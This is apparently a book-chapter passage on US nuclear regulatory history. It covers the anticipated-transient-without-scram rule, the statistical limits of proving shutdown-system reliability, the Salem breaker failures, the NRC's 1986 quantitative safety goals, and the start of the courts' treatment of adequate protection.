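In a pressurized-water reactor, the steam generators can boil dry in less than two minutes. The reactor's own water then heats up, expands and fills the pressurizer, so the safety valves discharge water instead of steam, and the pressure climbs steeply. The NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) compares the manufacturers' calculations of peak pressure, which were about 3,200 pounds per square inch for Westinghouse reactors and about 5,000 for some Babcock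 & Wilcox reactors. Normal pressure is about 2,250, and the staff wanted a limit of 3,200. Above that, pipes might break or valves might jam and keep emergency water out of the core.

In a boiling-water reactor, rising pressure shrinks the steam bubbles in the core, making the water denser. Denser water sustains the chain reaction better, so the power rises and pushes the pressure up further. Turning off the pumps that circulate water through the core lets bubbles form again, which cuts the power, but the operators must still inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, to stop the reaction. In either type of reactor, the core could melt unless power and pressure came down within a few minutes.

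### The target in WASH-1270

The AEC asked the manufacturers to study the problem. They replied that such an accident could burst the reactor vessel or its piping but that its probability was negligible. In September 1973, with the support of the ACRS, the AEC's staff took a different view in a report known as WASH-1270. The staff suggested that serious accidents of all kinds should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. According to the NRC, "serious" meant that an accident exceeded the dose limits in the 1962 siting rule. The staff allotted a tenth of the total to ATWS, or one in 10 million reactor-years. In 1978 the staff conceded that, although the one-in-a-million figure was widely used, its "genesis is unclear".

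WASH-1270 assumed that each reactor would need to scram once a year, so the shutdown system could fail no more than once in 10 million demands. The report questioned whether anyone could build a single system that reliable, or prove that it was, because one defect might disable all of its parts. It did not claim that existing systems were unreliable. It called for a second, different shutdown system in plants whose owners applied for permits after October 1976. Most plants with earlier applications would need any changes necessary to survive a failed scram.

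The industry answered that shutdown systems were so reliable that designers did not need to consider the accident. After 1975 it could also cite the Reactor Safety Study, in which ATWS contributed little to total risk. The NRC staff replied that the two plants in that study were unusually well protected. Surry had more capacity to relieve pressure than many pressurized-water reactors, and Peach Bottom had an automatic pump trip that many boiling-water reactors lacked. Newer calculations also showed that, even with the pump trip, operators injecting boron by hand would probably be too slow.

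### What a record without failures supports

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it has to work. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95 percent upper bound by asking how large p could be before a perfect record became a 1-in-20 stroke of luck:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand reactor-years without an ATWS therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the accident happens less than once in 333 reactor-years. If the shutdown system is tested monthly, the same thousand reactor-years include 12,000 tests. If the system passes every test, its failure rate is below one in 4,000 demands, with the same confidence.

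To support a claim that shutdown systems fail only once in a million demands, the industry would need 3 million tests without a failure. At one test a month, that would take a hundred reactors 2,500 years, or 250,000 reactor-years. The NRC staff gave the same figure in 1978 and calculated that even 50 percent confidence would take 58,000 reactor-years. WASH-1270's standard of one failure in 10 million demands was ten times stricter.

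If one of n tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. For 12,000 tests, that is a rise from one in 4,000 to about one in 2,500. The change is modest because the first bound already allowed for the possibility that the lack of failures was luck. The failure is much stronger evidence against a claim of near perfection. If the true rate were one in 10 million, the chance of at least one failure in 12,000 tests would be about one in 800.

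A nearly perfect system would produce a clean record, but so might one that missed the AEC's target a thousandfold.

### The failure rate of two breakers

The manufacturers got much lower figures by using fault trees, like those in the Reactor Safety Study, to calculate the system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, electricity holds the control rods above the core, and either of two circuit breakers can cut the power. If each breaker fails once in 1,000 demands, which a few thousand tests can establish, multiplying the two rates gives one double failure in a million demands. Showing that rate directly would have taken 3 million tests.

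As with pumps that share a switchboard, this calculation is wrong if breakers can fail from a common cause. If such a cause accounts for even 5 percent of breaker failures, double failures are about 50 times as frequent as calculated. Shared causes must account for no more than one breaker failure in 1,000 to keep their contribution within the one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3,000 breaker failures without a double failure. At one failure per 1,000 demands, that again means 3 million tests, as many as the assumption of independence was meant to replace.

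The manufacturers made a stronger argument about the rods and their drive mechanisms. A reactor has dozens of rods, and inserting about a fifth of them would probably keep the pressure within limits, so a dangerous failure would require most of the mechanisms to jam at nearly the same time, without any sign in earlier tests. The NRC staff agreed that independent failures could never cause this. They thought the manufacturers' studies gave some added confidence in the drives, but nobody could be sure that the studies had covered every cause that could jam many drives at once, or say how often the known causes would occur.

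### The relays at Kahl

The staff had one real example of a shared cause, from the Kahl boiling-water reactor in Germany. General Electric had supplied the design and components of its shutdown system. The system's relays were supposed to be fail-safe. A current through each coil held the contacts closed, and any interruption, including a power failure, would let them open and scram the reactor.

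The plant installed a complete new set of relays, and all of them worked when tested before the plant started up again. About two weeks later, a routine test found that none of them would open. The manufacturer had not heated a protective coating long enough to cure it. Once the relays were in service, heat from their coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts together. All the relays failed because they came from the same manufacturer and carried current all the time.

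This type of relay had a long and successful history. The trouble apparently began when the manufacturer moved its factory and the curing process changed slightly. The test before startup could not have revealed the defect because the coating had not yet hardened, so a statistician would have been wrong to count the test as a successful trial. Workers at the Monticello plant in Minnesota found the same defect in some of their relays before the reactor began operating.

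### Three counts of the same experience

The two sides disagreed about whether to count Kahl and which other reactors to include in the record. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, counted no failures. The table compares its estimate with the two made by government staff.

| | EPRI | AEC staff, 1973 | NRC staff, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | over 110,000 demands, about 75,000 of them on naval reactors | about 1,600 reactor-years, about 1,000 of them naval | nearly 700 reactor-years, none naval |
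| Failures counted | none | Kahl and the Hanford N-reactor | Kahl |
| Failure rate per demand, 50 percent confidence | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Failure rate per demand, 95 percent confidence | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

EPRI left out Kahl because engineers had found the cause and corrected it. The staff replied with the example of a system that has ten hidden defects, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably cause a failure within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but correcting it removes only a tenth of the risk. Repairs improve an unreliable system quickly because its defects soon cause failures, but a very reliable system has too few failures for engineers to find most of its defects. The staff's argument is persuasive, although nobody knew how many defects remained.

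The staff's treatment of the naval reactors' operating record was harder to evaluate. The staff had included this record in 1973, when it favored the industry's case, but excluded it in 1978 because it was classified and outsiders could not check it. They also said that EPRI had misinterpreted the record and that including it would not change their conclusion, but the public could not check that either.

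EPRI and the NRC staff even disagreed about what counted as a trial. EPRI proposed counting 100 to 200 tests a year at each boiling-water reactor, because workers tested parts of the system so often. The NRC staff counted only the monthly tests of the whole system, because testing one channel gives little evidence about a defect that affects every channel.

These disputes mattered less than either side's effort suggests, because both sides' figures put ATWS above the limit the staff now proposed, one in a million reactor-years. The staff settled on a working figure of one failure in about 33,000 demands, which allowed for some improvement in future systems. With six significant transients a year, that meant an ATWS about once in 5,000 reactor-years. EPRI expected three such transients a year. Combined with its own central estimate of the failure rate, this gives one ATWS in 110,000 reactor-years,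 still nine times the limit. The industry therefore had to argue that the limit was too strict or that most such events would do little harm. *Anticipated transients without scram*, a 1980 article in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, instead defended calculations built up from component failures and concluded that ATWS was an insignificant part of the risk.

The staff had relaxed their 1973 target tenfold and stopped demanding a second shutdown system, since nobody had proposed an acceptable design. They now wanted fixed engineering requirements, because nine years of argument over the probabilities had produced no agreement. The NRC's Regulatory Requirements Review Committee nonetheless criticized the staff for relying too heavily on probability estimates.

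### Browns Ferry and Salem

In June 1980 operators at Browns Ferry tried to scram a boiling-water reactor during a routine shutdown, and 76 of the 185 control rods did not go all the way in. Water had collected in the piping meant to receive the discharge from the rod drives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* discusses this partial failure. Two years earlier, the NRC staff had written that no failure of rods or drives had come anywhere close to preventing a scram.

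The automatic system failed completely at Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey. On February 22, 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when low water in a steam generator triggered a scram signal. Neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The plant's staff looked into why the operator had intervened, but they restarted the reactor without noticing that the breakers had failed.

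On February 25, at 12 percent power, both breakers failed again. This time the operators took about 30 seconds to scram the reactor, and the investigation that followed also uncovered the first failure. The manual switch had worked because it also energized a second coil in each breaker. This coil was in effect a backup with a different mechanism, and the automatic signal did not use it.

Neither event damaged the plant. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, an article from the NRC's office for analyzing operating data, identifies the failure at Salem as the first time a U.S. commercial plant had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal. At full power, the operators would have had less time, about 100 seconds before the pressure exceeded the limit, according to calculations for Westinghouse plants. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then,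 according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

If the breakers had failed independently, once in 1,000 demands each, two double failures in four days would have been practically impossible. But they had the same defect, which was still there when the reactor restarted. In June an NRC official, Roger Mattson, told a meeting on electrical systems that nobody had tested how long breakers of this kind would last.

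### Diverse equipment in place of a proven failure rate

The NRC had published three possible rules for comment in November 1981. Its staff favored evaluating each reactor, Commissioner Joseph Hendrie favored a program to assure reliability, and a group of utilities favored a list of equipment for each type of plant. Of the 39 comments, 31 came from utilities, and the most common view was that no rule was necessary. After Salem, the staff recommended a version of the utilities' approach. Minogue (1983) forwarded the draft in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, arguing that existing systems might cope well with separate random failures but remained vulnerable to failures with a common cause.

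The commissioners issued the final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. Its requirements varied by manufacturer:

- All pressurized-water reactors needed equipment, independent of the normal shutdown system, that would automatically trip the turbine and start the emergency feedwater.
- Those made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also needed a second, different system for triggering a scram.
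- General Electric's boiling-water reactors needed a separate way to trigger rod insertion, an automatic pump trip and a minimum capacity for injecting boron.

No plant had to prove a failure rate. If a shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands and an independent backup fails once in 100, both fail together once in a million demands. About 30,000 successful tests of the first and 300 of the second would support those rates. The regulator must still assume that the two systems are independent, but that assumption is more credible when they are diverse, meaning that they use different parts, signals and methods. A defect that makes one manufacturer's relays stick would not affect a different device made elsewhere.

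The second scram systems were not fully diverse from the first, because both inserted the same control rods. In 1978 the staff had found similar proposals difficult to accept, since they would meet the target only if the rods and drives failed no more than about once in 10 million demands. By 1983 the staff had an easier goal of no more than one ATWS severe enough to threaten the core in 100,000 reactor-years.

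In December 1984 the NRC decided not to require a second scram system in Westinghouse reactors, including Salem, although its staff had recommended one after the accident there. In a pressurized-water reactor, the chain reaction usually weakens as the water heats up, which limits the pressure. The NRC expected this effect to be too weak for only about 1 percent of the time between refuelings in Westinghouse plants, compared with up to half the time in the other two makes. It based its decision on that difference and on improvements to the breakers. This was a reasonable way to judge the consequences, but it left less backup against a shared defect in the plants where the evidence of one was clearest.

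### Cost and later experience

The 1983 draft put the cost at $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant, or about $525 million for the industry. In 2003 the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* reported that the rule had cost $166 million for 102 plants, compared with an expected $354 million. The whole difference arose because the new equipment caused fewer false shutdowns than analysts had predicted. Both totals include the same $142 million for design, installation, operation and maintenance, so the comparison does not show whether the equipment itself cost what the NRC had expected. The ACRS had asked for the actual cost when it reviewed the draft.

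The best-documented improvement came from reducing the number of events that required a scram, which the NRC had recommended but not mandated. Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor-year in 1983 to about 0.5 in the late 1990s, though including manual scrams would roughly double the later figure. Even if the shutdown systems were no more reliable than before, the drop in automatic scrams would make an ATWS about eight times rarer. The NRC could measure the drop directly because scrams were common enough to count.

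Shutdown reliability remained much harder to measure. No plant in the NRC's review had suffered a complete failure of the system since 1984. But Westinghouse reactors had added only about 5,200 demands by 1995, and a clean record of that length supports a failure rate no better than one in 1,700. Analysts got different answers depending on how they used the data:

| Method | Westinghouse | General Electric |
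|---|---|---|
| Whole-system failures divided by all demands to 1995 | 1 in 10,000 (Salem) | 1 in 8,100 (Browns Ferry) |
| Model built from component failures, 1984 to 1995 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 170,000 |

The NRC used the second row when it concluded that every type of reactor had met the goal of no more than one severe ATWS in 100,000 reactor-years. For General Electric plants, it calculated about one in a million. The same calculation with the first row's figure gives about one in 45,000, which misses the goal. Westinghouse plants meet the goal with either figure. The first row may be too pessimistic because it includes a failure whose cause engineers had since addressed. EPRI had made the same argument about Kahl, and 20 more years of operating data still could not settle it.

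New shared causes of failure also kept appearing. In the 1990s several plants found that control rods were dropping slowly or stopping before they were fully in. In some cases the cause was distorted fuel that had stayed in the reactor longer than earlier fuel. So few rods stuck that the reactors could still shut down. But nobody had considered this problem when writing the 1984 rule, and a second system for triggering a scram would not free a jammed rod.

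## The 1986 safety goals: putting a number on acceptable risk

In 1973 the AEC's staff proposed a limit of one serious accident in a million reactor-years, but it had no official standing. In 1976 the ACRS offered Congress the same figure as an interim criterion but defined a serious accident differently, as one with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash.

On May 16, 1979, seven weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the ACRS recommended that the NRC consider setting quantitative safety goals for power reactors. According to the NRC's history of the goals, the committee acknowledged that risk was hard to quantify and that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but it thought numbers could serve as yardsticks for that judgment. The commissioners asked the committee to develop the idea. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries then urged the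 agency to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

### The committee's trial proposal

The ACRS sent the commissioners a trial set of goals in October 1980. It proposed two numbers for each kind of risk: an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower figure as the goal. Owners would have to make further improvements if the benefits justified the cost.

Some of the numbers applied to the reactor itself, including a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years and a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. The committee wanted both because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the goal required, because of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures. The containment therefore had to provide the rest of the protection.

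The committee also proposed limits on the risk to the people living closest to the plant and to society as a whole. It based the limit for society on coal plants, whose pollution it estimated killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. A 1,000-megawatt plant produces that much electricity in about 14 months at full power. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The limits for early deaths were five times stricter.

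The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that killed many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths, N, to a power slightly above one:

equivalent deaths = N^1.2

An accident that kills ten people counts as much as about 16 accidents that kill one person each, and an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 of them. Farmer had bent his limit line in 1967 for the same reason, to give large accidents more weight.

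The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, also proposed a limit of one serious core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, so that accidents like Three Mile Island would happen no more than about once in several decades. Chauncey Starr, by then at EPRI, argued that protecting their investment often constrained owners more strictly than public safety did. He wanted the NRC to concentrate on features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment and remote sites. Two engineers at General Atomic, a reactor manufacturer, proposed limiting property damage as well as deaths.

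### From the 1982 draft to the 1986 policy

After two public workshops in 1981, the commissioners published a draft policy in February 1982. They revised it in March 1983 for a two-year trial and adopted a final version in 1986. The table shows how the numbers changed. A person-rem, the unit in the cost test, is one rem of radiation received by one person.

| | 1982 draft | 1983 trial policy | 1986 policy |
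|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths | 0.1 percent of the risk from other accidents, within 1 mile | same | same |
| Cancer deaths | 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes, within 50 miles | same | same, but within 10 miles |
| Core melt | less than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | same, but subordinate to the health objectives | no figure |
| Cost test | $1,000 per person-rem avoided, for improvements beyond the guidelines | same price, mainly for plants that missed an objective | no figure |
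| Large release | no figure | no figure | less than 1 in a million reactor-years, proposed for study |

The commissioners had dropped much of the committee's scheme by 1982. They set one number for each risk instead of two, gave no extra weight to accidents with many deaths, and set no numerical limit on total deaths.

The commissioners barred the use of the goals in licensing during the trial. In that period, the staff compared several past decisions with the goals and found the decisions generally consistent with them. But the result depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties, so it was weak evidence that the numbers were right.

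The change from 50 miles to 10 made the cancer objective stricter. Travers (2000), then the NRC's executive director, explains in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that a larger area gives a lower average risk. A circle with a 50-mile radius has 25 times the area of one with a 10-mile radius. If people were spread evenly and only those within 10 miles were in danger, averaging over the larger circle would make the risk look 25 times smaller.

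The commissioners dropped the core-melt figure against the advice of the ACRS, which had asked them in 1985 to give it more attention. In 1983 the commissioners had warned that the figure might need revision as researchers learned more about damaged cores. In the final policy they replaced it with a more ambitious aim that had no number, "reasonable assurance" that no American plant would have a severe core-damage accident. They added that such an accident could reduce public confidence in nuclear power even if it harmed nobody.

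The ACRS feared that the cost figure would make cost-benefit analysis the main factor in safety decisions, when it should be only one of several. The commissioners left the subject to later guidance for the staff. Both measures soon returned in the NRC's working guidance, which used a core damage frequency and a price for avoided radiation.

The commissioners approved the policy in June 1986, in Palladino's last weeks as chairman. The Los Angeles Times' short report, *The Nation* (1986), gave the limit on cancer deaths but no figure for how often a reactor might melt down. Palladino's successor, Lando Zech, signed the policy in August. Commissioners Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal agreed to it but added separate views.

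### Two goals and two health objectives

The policy has two safety goals, stated in words:

- Individual members of the public should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants.
- The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks to society.

Two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) serve as numerical tests of these goals. The first concerns prompt deaths, which occur soon after an accident and are caused by a high dose of radiation. For an average person living within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of such a death should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. If nobody lives that close, the analyst assumes that one person lives a mile away. Under the second objective, the risk of a fatal cancer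 caused by the plant, for the population within 10 miles, should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

National death statistics turn these percentages into numbers. Around 1980, accidents killed just over 100,000 of about 227 million Americans each year, or nearly 5 in 10,000. Cancer killed a little over 400,000, or nearly 2 in 1,000. The objectives are therefore about

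0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer

If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant that just meets the first objective, the plant would cause an average of one prompt death among them every 1,000 years. If 100,000 people live within 10 miles, about 200 of them die of cancer each year from other causes. A plant that just meets the second objective would add an average of one cancer death every five years.

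The commissioners chose 0.1 percent because they thought it low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry. They said that a plant above 0.1 percent would not necessarily pose a significant risk. They also insisted that they were discussing "acceptable risks, not acceptable deaths" (reprinted in Travers, 2001, *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*).

### Core damage and large releases as substitutes

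To test a plant directly against the health objectives, analysts have to estimate how often the core will be damaged, how often the containment will then fail, where the wind will carry the radioactivity and how quickly people will leave. Each step adds uncertainty, and the last two depend more on the plant's surroundings than on its design. In May 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy of simpler tests, with the two goals at the top, followed by the health objectives, the limit on large releases, and targets for the plant's own performance.

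The commissioners supported this approach and in June 1990 endorsed a core damage frequency (CDF) below one in 10,000 reactor-years as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". For the next generation of water-cooled reactors, they also accepted a target of no more than one containment failure in ten core damage accidents. Together, these figures meant that an owner could not rely entirely on either preventing an accident or limiting its effects.

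The limit on large releases caused more trouble, because nobody had defined a large release. In 1989 the staff suggested defining it as any release that could cause one early death outside the plant. The commissioners believed that a limit of one in a million on such releases would be at most ten times stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the staff found that any definition would make the limit stricter than those objectives by several orders of magnitude.

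For example, suppose 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release kills one of them. If such releases happen once in a million years, the average person's risk is one in a billion per year, or 1/500 of what the health objective allows. In June 1993, the NRC gave up trying to define a large release.

EPRI offered a more practical measure in 1995, the large early release frequency. The NRC's staff adopted it in 1997 for judging changes to existing plants. They defined a large early release as a significant, unmitigated release that happens before nearby residents can evacuate and could cause prompt health effects, and they set a guideline of one such release per 100,000 reactor-years. A plant at that level meets the prompt-death objective if a large early release would have no more than a 1-in-20 chance of killing the average person living within a mile.

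The next table works through the chain for one plant, using invented numbers. Its core is damaged on average once in 20,000 reactor-years. One in ten of these accidents leads to a large early release, which gives the average person within a mile a 1-in-50 chance of prompt death. For simplicity, every core damage accident gives the average person within 10 miles a 1-in-250 chance of fatal cancer.

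| Measure | Calculation | Plant's result | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | assumed | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release | 1/20,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Prompt death within 1 mile | 1/200,000 × 1/50 | 1 in 10 million | 5 in 10 million |
| Fatal cancer within 10 miles | 1/20,000 × 1/250 | 2 in 10 million | 2 in a million |

The plant meets every benchmark, but by different margins. If its core were damaged five times as often, once in 4,000 reactor-years, it would still just meet the prompt-death objective and would be well within the cancer objective. Among a hundred such plants, a core would be damaged about once every 40 years. The public would probably not tolerate that rate, but the health objectives alone would allow it, so the core damage benchmark is also needed.

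Even that benchmark falls short of the commissioners' stated aim of no such accident at any American plant. It equals the rate Palladino gave in 1985, which implied a substantial chance of core damage somewhere in the country within a few decades.

### NUREG-1150 and its five plants

The NRC tested the improved methods on five plants in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150. Sandia National Laboratories did the main technical work. The study covered plants with different containments so that the researchers could see how each would behave in a severe accident. Two of the plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, had been the subjects of the Reactor Safety Study. As *NUREG-1150 risk assessment results* describes, Surry had a dry containment kept below atmospheric pressure, Sequoyah in Tennessee used ice to condense steam, Peach Bottom had General Electric's small Mark I design, and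 Grand Gulf in Mississippi had the later Mark III. The fifth plant was Zion, a pressurized-water reactor in Illinois.

The mean estimated frequency of core damage from causes inside the plant was about 40 per million reactor-years at Surry, nearly 60 at Sequoyah, and 4 or 5 at Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf. Zion's estimate was about 340, more than three times the benchmark of 100. The researchers recalculated it after modifications to the plant and got about 60.

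They also gave a range for each plant, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their calculated distribution. Surry's range ran from about 7 to 130 in a million, and its top exceeded the benchmark even though the mean met it. At Grand Gulf, the top of the range was about 70 times the bottom. Rasmussen's team had claimed an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, which makes the top of the range 25 times the bottom.

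These ranges cover only the uncertainties that the analysts included in the calculation. The NRC warned in the report that readers should treat core damage frequencies below one in 100,000 with caution, because of remaining uncertainties such as events the analysts had not considered. The mean estimates for Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf were below that level. The study also estimated core damage from external causes at only two of the five plants.

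The NRC had learned from the Reactor Safety Study to seek outside criticism before publication. In June 1989 the commissioners set up a committee under Herbert Kouts to review the second draft of NUREG-1150. According to Taylor's *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, the committee examined how well the second draft answered criticism of the first and whether the study should ignore accidents below some very low frequency. The American Nuclear Society appointed its own review committee.

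### Goals and adequate protection

The safety goals could have given adequate protection a numerical meaning. In February 1989, the ACRS proposed an indirect way to do this. A plant would still show it was adequately safe by complying with the regulations, but the NRC would judge those regulations by whether the plants licensed under them, taken as a class, met the safety goals. This would have addressed the circularity in the legal standard by giving the agency something other than its own approval to test its rules against. The staff regarded the goals as aspirations that the industry would seek but might not reach.

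In June 1990, the commissioners rejected a formal link between the safety goals and adequate protection. They described adequate protection as "a case by case finding" based on the plant, its site and the whole body of regulations, and saw no need for a general definition. They encouraged the staff to consider the goals when writing rules, but not when deciding on a particular license. A sample of PRAs suggested that existing plants were safer than the health objectives required, but the commissioners thought the results too uncertain for the objectives to become licensing standards.

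In the same memorandum, the commissioners noted a related problem with the word "credible" in the 1962 siting rule. The staff had sometimes given it a numerical meaning stricter than the limit on large releases, so the agency was asking some plants to plan for accidents rarer than the ones its safety goals were meant to prevent. The commissioners told the staff to deal with the inconsistency.

The NRC had good reasons to keep the health objectives out of licensing. The Lewis committee had shown how unreliable a PRA's estimate of total risk could be, and two competent teams could disagree about whether the same plant met the objectives. Travers later added that adequate protection also depends on things such as sound construction, maintenance and quality assurance, which a risk estimate does not fully capture. Because the goals were not law, the NRC could still order improvements at a plant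 that met them if new information revealed an unexpected danger.

In 1990 the commissioners called the goals a definition of "how safe is safe enough" and told the staff to use them as guidance on how far to go when proposing safety improvements. The staff could therefore cite a favorable risk estimate as a reason not to require an improvement, but an unfavorable estimate did not by itself show that a plant was unsafe. If the estimates are too uncertain to show that a plant is unsafe, regulators should be cautious about using them to decide against improvements.

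### What the health objectives leave out

The most serious omission is the loss of land. After a large release, authorities can protect people by moving them away and banning local food, which reduces the number of cancers but can leave towns and farms empty for years. Travers describes calculations in which people leave if they would otherwise receive more than 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. A stricter limit means fewer cancers but more lost land, so the plant looks better by the NRC's measure even though the accident displaces more people.

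In April 1986, two months before the commissioners approved the policy, the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine contaminated large areas and forced the authorities to evacuate whole towns. NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that land contamination could be a major social effect of an accident and that the goals did not address it.

The NRC replied that it already counted property damage when it weighed the cost of a proposed improvement, and that its tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were poor. The first reply is only partly convincing, because the agency makes that comparison only after someone proposes an improvement. The tools were indeed poor in 2000, but the same kind of uncertainty had not stopped the NRC from setting objectives for deaths.

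Later research made this omission more important. In a study begun in 2007, the NRC modeled severe accidents at Surry and Peach Bottom in greater detail. According to World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences*, the study found that the accidents it analyzed would cause "essentially zero immediate deaths". If that is right, a plant could meet the prompt-death objective almost regardless of how often such accidents damaged its core, and the objective would do little to limit accidents that forced people to leave the surrounding land.

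The health objectives also do not limit the total number of deaths an accident may cause. The ACRS pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective concerns individual risk, because the result does not depend on how many people are affected. If a million people live within 10 miles of one plant and 10,000 live near another, both plants can have the same average risk, although the first would cause a hundred times as many deaths. The objective excludes people farther away, who may receive small doses but are far more numerous. The NRC answered that protecting the people at greatest risk also protects everyone else, and that it counted doses out to 50 miles when weighing costs.

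Critics could also object to the commissioners' use of mean estimates for comparison with the objectives. Suppose analysts are confident that one plant's core damage frequency is 10 in a million. For a second plant, they think there is a 90 percent chance that it is 1 in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is about 91 in a million. Both plants have a mean of 10 in a million, but a regulator has much more reason to investigate the second. In March 1986 the ACRS complained that the draft policy gave no proper guidance on using such uncertain information in decisions.

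The mean partly reflects uncertainty. In the second case, it is ten times the most likely value because the small chance of a high frequency raises it. The commissioners also told analysts to examine the main uncertainties and to support their results with deterministic arguments and defense in depth. This approach works well for uncertainties the analysts know about, but accident sequences they have missed do not affect the mean.

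The commissioners left out sabotage for a different reason. They had "no basis" for measuring the risk, and promised to do everything necessary to keep it low. Inventing a probability would not have helped, since attackers can study a plant's defenses and choose where to strike. But the health objectives are supposed to show how much a plant adds to its neighbors' risk of death, and without sabotage they cover only part of that risk.

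The objectives also depend on the other risks people face. In 2022, accidents killed more than 220,000 Americans, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated the prompt-death objective from that figure, the permitted risk would rise from 5 to nearly 7 in 10 million, even though reactors had not changed. The agency has avoided this problem by continuing to use the older number. The second goal has a similar weakness, because nuclear power looks safer compared with coal than with a cleaner source. A plant can meet both health objectives without anyone comparing it with other ways of making electricity.

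A comparison with everyday risks still has an advantage over a bare probability, because most people have some idea of how dangerous ordinary life is. The commissioners also left a wide margin by choosing 0.1 percent, so modest changes in the background risk matter little.

### The failed revision of 1997 to 2001

By the mid-1990s the NRC was using figures for core damage and large early releases that did not appear in its policy. In August 1996 the ACRS recommended making the core damage frequency a fundamental safety goal, and the following July Chairman Shirley Jackson asked the staff for their views. Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, set out broader aims, including aligning the policy with current practice and clarifying the goals' role in regulation.

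In May 1998 the ACRS also returned to its 1980 idea of setting two numbers, an upper limit and a goal. Above the limit, the NRC would act immediately. Between the limit and the goal, it would look for improvements worth their cost, and below the goal it would require nothing more. The staff replied that the agency's rules already had a similar structure, with adequate protection as the upper limit. But that limit had no number, and the staff were not ready to propose one.

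Few people at a public workshop in November 1999 wanted a new policy. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, doubted that PRAs were valid and feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules. Industry representatives worried that making the core damage figure a fundamental goal would create a much stricter standard. NRC staff and people from the national laboratories tended to support an update.

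Travers proposed a compromise in March 2000. Preventing severe core damage would become a third goal, stated in words, with supporting figures of one in 10,000 for core damage and one in 100,000 for large early releases. The NRC would drop the old limit of one in a million on large releases. He recommended against a numerical goal for land contamination but wanted the policy to say that there should be "no adverse impact on the environment".

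In June the commissioners accepted most of this, but they refused to add the third goal and replaced the environmental statement with a promise to consider the need to minimize harm. They also wanted the policy to state plainly that the goals were not limits. Travers sent them a finished draft in January 2001, but they declined to issue it and told the staff to propose a more significant revision once the NRC had made more progress in using risk information in its rules. The agency had still not changed the 1986 policy when it published its history of the goals in 2025.

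Britain and Canada have adopted measures that the NRC considered and left out. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses pairs of numbers, an upper level and a lower objective, much as the ACRS proposed in 1980. For a member of the public's risk of death from accidents at a site, the two numbers are one in 10,000 and one in a million a year. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, they are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year. For new plants, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission limits releases of cesium-137, which can contaminate land for decades. Releases large enough to require long-term relocation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years.

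## The backfit rule and the courts: when cost may limit safety

The commissioners had declined to define "adequate protection" with a number, so disputes over the phrase often ended in court. Judges had to decide how sure the agency must be that a plant is safe and, later, whether the agency may consider the cost of that safety.

### How much proof the law requires

Three labor unions challenged the conditional permit the AEC had granted for Fermi 1 in 1956. They argued that the agency should have found the plant safe before letting the company build it. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the AEC, holding that a construction permit did not require the same definitive safety finding as an operating license. According to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, the Court noted that Congress had meant to give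 the agency wide latitude with a new technology and a growing industry.

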